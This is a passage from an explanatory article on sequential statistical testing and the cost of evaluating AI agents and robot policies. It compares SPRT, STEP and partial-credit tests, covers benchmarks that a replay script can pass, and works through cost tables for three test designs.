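- The researchers check false alarms and power separately, by simulating agents with known pass rates or by breaking a real agent on purpose. A method that never reports a regression has a perfect false-alarm rate. Pinning down a 5% rate to within one point takes about 1,800 simulated tests.
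- The results cover a range of true pass rates, including those between the two thresholds, where sequential tests are slowest.
- The comparison gives the average cost, its spread and the worst case. A team with a fixed budget may prefer a test that always costs $120 to one that averages $75 and sometimes costs $400.
- The bill includes calibration, judging, the original cost of stored runs, and runs that the tester abandons when the test stops.

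The last condition raises the question of how to count calibration that several tests share. *Combining Control Variates and Likelihood Ratios for Variance Reduction in Simulation* (2026), which deals with pricing calculations, takes a sensible approach. It reports each method's efficiency twice, once without the pilot runs that tuned it and once with those runs counted in full against a single calculation. The second figure understates the efficiency of a method that people will reuse, but with both figures readers can work out the efficiency for their own number of uses.

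None of the six headline figures meets all these conditions. Robotics research comes closer, probably because a wasted robot trial takes up hours of someone's time.

### Two robots with unknown success rates

Roboticists often need to know whether a new *policy*, the program that controls a robot, is better than the old one. They usually run only 10 to 60 trials, because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test for this comparison. Developers who compare two versions of a software agent have the same problem.

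Wald's test can't be used directly because it tests one stated pass rate against another, and here both are unknown. The hypothesis that the new policy is no better covers every pair of pass rates in which the new policy's is equal or lower, such as 0.50 against 0.50 or 0.90 against 0.90. A rule that is safe for one pair may be unsafe for another. Suppose the new policy is five successes ahead after 50 trials of each policy. That lead is 1.7 standard deviations if both have a true pass rate of 90%, but only 1 if both have a true pass rate of 50%, and chance alone will often produce a lead that small.

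STEP computes its stopping rule before the first trial. The tester chooses α and a maximum number of trials per policy, say 5% and 500. The rule depends only on how many trials each policy has had and how many it has passed. For each trial number, STEP sets the pairs of pass counts at which testing stops. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the chance of a false alarm so far within a rising limit. With these settings, the limit rises by 0.01 percentage points per trial and reaches 5% at trial 500. The limit must hold across a grid of cases in which the two policies are equally good, because false alarms are most likely in those cases. Finding the largest set of stopping points is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

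Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two other sequential tests at the same 5% false-alarm rate, on the same simulated data. They used 45 pairs of success rates, from 0.05 against 0.15 up to 0.85 against 0.95, with 5,000 simulated sequences per pair to measure power and 400 to measure false alarms. With only 400 sequences, the false-alarm estimate for a single pair can be off by about two percentage points. They also ran an SPRT that was given the true rates, which no real tester would have, to see how much improvement was still possible. All of these tests stayed within the false-alarm limit, but an ordinary fixed-sample test exceeded it when recomputed after every trial.

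SAVI remains valid however long the test runs, but has lower power when the policies' success rates are only ten percentage points apart. Lai was slow when both success rates were close to 0% or 100%. A comparison at a single pair of success rates could have missed either weakness.

The "up to 40%" in the abstract is a saving over these rival tests, and it depends on the task. These are the trials per policy that each test took to reach a decision on three simulated robot tasks, with α = 0.01:

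| Task | Success rates | SAVI | Lai | STEP | SPRT that knows the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 33 | 35 | 33 | 26 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 192 | 123 | 119 | 128 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 329 | 403 | 199 | 135 |

STEP took 40% fewer trials than the better competing method on the cube task, 3% fewer on the eggplant task and no fewer on the spoon task. Each entry comes from one sequence of trials, so a small gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

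The savings over fixed designs are less convincing. In one experiment, two policies for a real robot folding a towel had success rates of 56% and 92%, and the sequential tests stopped after 20 to 23 trials per policy instead of the planned 50. But for a gap that large, a fixed-sample test with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 needs only 22 trials per policy. With the sequential tests, the researchers didn't have to know the gap beforehand. When the gap was smaller (59% against 68%), none of the tests reached a decision in 100 trials.

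Testing both versions on the same tasks removes some noise, but it can also show that an apparent lead rests on very few tasks. Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compared ways of getting answers from a language model before a deadline, using the same prompts for each. The leader changed with the task and the deadline. In the comparison with the strongest evidence for a lead, the two methods had different results on only three of 120 prompts. That evidence scored 3.7 on a scale where a 5% false-alarm rate requires 20 for a single comparison and 1,440 for all 72 tested together.

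### Partial credit

A robot that does 90% of a job and then drops the cup gets the same score as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential comparison to scores between 0 and 1. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 multiply the stake by 1.2. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, as in the bets against a run described earlier. At 20, the test declares the new policy better.

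Graded scores can be much more informative than pass/fail results when most trials end the same way. Suppose an old version of an agent finishes a hard task 2% of the time and a new version 6% of the time. A fixed-sample test with the usual error rates needs 407 trials of each version to detect this difference from passes and failures. Now suppose the old version completes 40% of the task on average and the new one 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting that difference takes 27 trials of each, because almost every failure now contributes to the comparison instead of only the rare successes.

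Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing trials of robot policies on five simulated and five real tasks. The researchers who collected the data had fixed the partial-credit rules in advance, with six to eight levels per task:

| Trials needed | Simulated tasks | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass or fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

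On simulated tasks, stopping early saved 36% of the planned trials, and switching to partial credit saved 53% of the remaining trials. On real robots, the savings were 25% and 24%. The "planned" row has the same weakness as before, because nobody had chosen the planned trial counts as the minimum for a stated δ. The comparison between pass-or-fail and partial credit is more reliable because both use the same trials and the same α.

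However, partial credit doesn't meet the first condition, because it measures progress rather than success. A new version of a coding agent may pass more of the hidden tests on average but fully fix fewer bugs, and a half-fixed bug is still a problem for the customer. Partial credit is a good way to choose between prototypes, but if a release decision depends on how many jobs the agent finishes, the test needs to measure that.

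### A cheap test of the wrong thing

D'Oro and colleagues take this objection further and argue that a cheap evaluation is no bargain if it measures the wrong quantity. Most benchmarks for computer-use agents start each task from exactly the same screen every time. The researchers recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a script of about 1 MB that repeats the same clicks without looking at the screen:

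| Benchmark | Leading model | Script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks, varied) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script does so well because it needs only one successful run per task to copy. If the model passes a task 30% of the time and the researchers record five runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. More careful statistics can't fix this, because a sequential test on a fixed starting screen would still certify the script, while meeting its stated error rates and using few tokens.

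DigiWorld, their own benchmark, varies the user's data, the visual theme, the starting screen and details of the task, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. They propose sampling from these and running 387 scenarios 20 times each, or 7,740 runs per model. At the earlier price of $2.79 per run, the runs would cost about $21,600. They defend this cost as necessary for a meaningful result and note that parallel machines can finish the runs in a few hours.

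This is a good argument against fixing the starting screen, but a weaker one against running fewer trials. A tester can draw a random combination for every run and still stop early, if the goal is to estimate the average over all combinations. In the researchers' own data, about 68% of the combinations had a success rate of 0% and the rest 100%, so repeats add little, as on the steady benchmark described earlier. A tester would learn much more by using the same 7,740 runs to try twenty different combinations per scenario.

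### One test, three designs

Suppose a developer wants to test a new version of an agent for a drop from 0.90 to 0.80, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, on tasks drawn at random. Each run uses 400,000 tokens: 370,000 cached, 24,000 new and 6,000 written by the model. At the GPT-6 Astra prices given earlier, the tokens cost $0.97. Renting a container for the 20 minutes a run takes adds $0.12, for a total of $1.09. The developer can run as many agents in parallel as needed.

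The first design is the fixed-sample test, with all 102 runs at once.

The second is an SPRT that checks the results after every ten runs. Because it checks less often, the running total is usually well past a boundary when the test stops. With Wald's boundaries of 2.89 and −2.25, the test would have a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a miss rate of about 7%, and would average 67 runs for an agent at 0.90 and 73 for one at 0.80. These error rates are lower than required, and achieving them takes extra runs. Moving the boundaries to 2.40 and −2.00 raises the error rates to about 4.5% and 8%, still within the limits, and lowers both averages to about 61 runs.

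The third design is the same SPRT with a cheaper judge, which costs $0.02 per grade and is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures. With this judge, success rates of 0.90 and 0.80 are measured as 0.82 and 0.74. Wald's approximations give 111 to 121 runs for this narrower gap, and checking after every ten runs adds a few, so 120 is a fair estimate.

| Design | Average runs at 0.90 | at 0.85 | at 0.80 | Tokens at 0.90 | Time at 0.90 |
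|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 102 | 102 | 102 | 41 million | 20 minutes |
| SPRT, one run at a time | 54 | 80 | 54 | 22 million | 18 hours |
| SPRT in tens | 61 | 92 | 61 | 24 million | 2 hours |
| SPRT in tens, cheaper judge | 120 | 175 | 120 | 48 million | 4 hours |

Batches of ten take seven more runs than checking after every run but save 16 hours. The saving over the fixed-sample test is 40% for an agent at either threshold but only 10% for one at 0.85. The batched test averages about 33 runs for an agent at 0.95 and about 27 for one at 0.70. Some tests take much longer. For an agent at 0.90, one test in nine takes more than 100 runs and one in a hundred takes more than about 200. For an agent at 0.85, three in ten take more than 100 runs and one in a hundred takes more than about 340.

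The cheaper judge needs calibration, because the developer has to know its error rates to set the thresholds. Suppose the trusted judge grades 400 stored runs for this purpose, which pins down the apparent pass rate to within a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is still not negligible against a gap of 8 points, but the figures below treat the error rates as known. They also assume that the trusted judge is always right, that grading takes no time and that 20 tests share the calibration, so each test pays for 20 trusted grades. For an agent at 0.90, the average total is then:

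| Price of a trusted grade | Price of an hour's wait | Fixed-sample test | SPRT in tens | SPRT in tens, cheaper judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0 | $121 | **$73** | $135 |
| $20 | $0 | $2,151 | $1,286 | **$533** |
| $0.10 | $60 | **$141** | $195 | $375 |
| $20 | $60 | $2,171 | $1,408 | **$773** |

Each design is the cheapest in at least one row. The SPRT with the trusted judge costs least when grading and waiting are both cheap. Switching to the cheaper judge then raises the total, because the extra runs cost more than the grades it saves. The cheaper judge becomes the less expensive choice once a trusted grade costs more than about $1.60, but only if at least seven tests share its calibration, which takes 400 trusted grades. A single test would never recover that cost, since the ordinary SPRT uses only 61 trusted grades. The developer may also have to repeat the calibration if an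 update changes how the agent writes its reports.

Including the cost of waiting can reverse the order of the first two designs. The batched SPRT saves $49 over the fixed-sample test but takes about an hour and 40 minutes longer, so it is worth using only if an hour's delay costs less than about $29. The delay costs nothing for an overnight check, but running all 102 at once is probably cheaper when customers are waiting for a fix. Fixed designs gain the most from parallel machines. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines.

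Keeping ten runs going at all times, instead of waiting for the slowest in each batch, reduces the delay when run times vary. But up to nine runs will still be under way when there are enough results to decide the test, and the provider will charge for the tokens they have used.

If the trusted judge is a person, grading also takes time, and the $20 rows make the ordinary SPRT look better than it is. If an expert returned each batch the next day, the test would take about six days. The fixed-sample test would wait for the expert only once, and a test using the cheaper judge wouldn't wait at all, because that judge is already calibrated.

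Caching also affects the choice of test. If all input were billed at the headline price of $10 per million tokens, with no discount for cached tokens, a run would cost $4.36 instead of $1.09. The SPRT would still save 40%, but this would be $183 instead of $49, and the developer would accept a delay that cost up to about $108 an hour. A tester who calculates the saving from token counts and headline prices would therefore choose the slower test in many cases where the faster one is cheaper once the delay is included.
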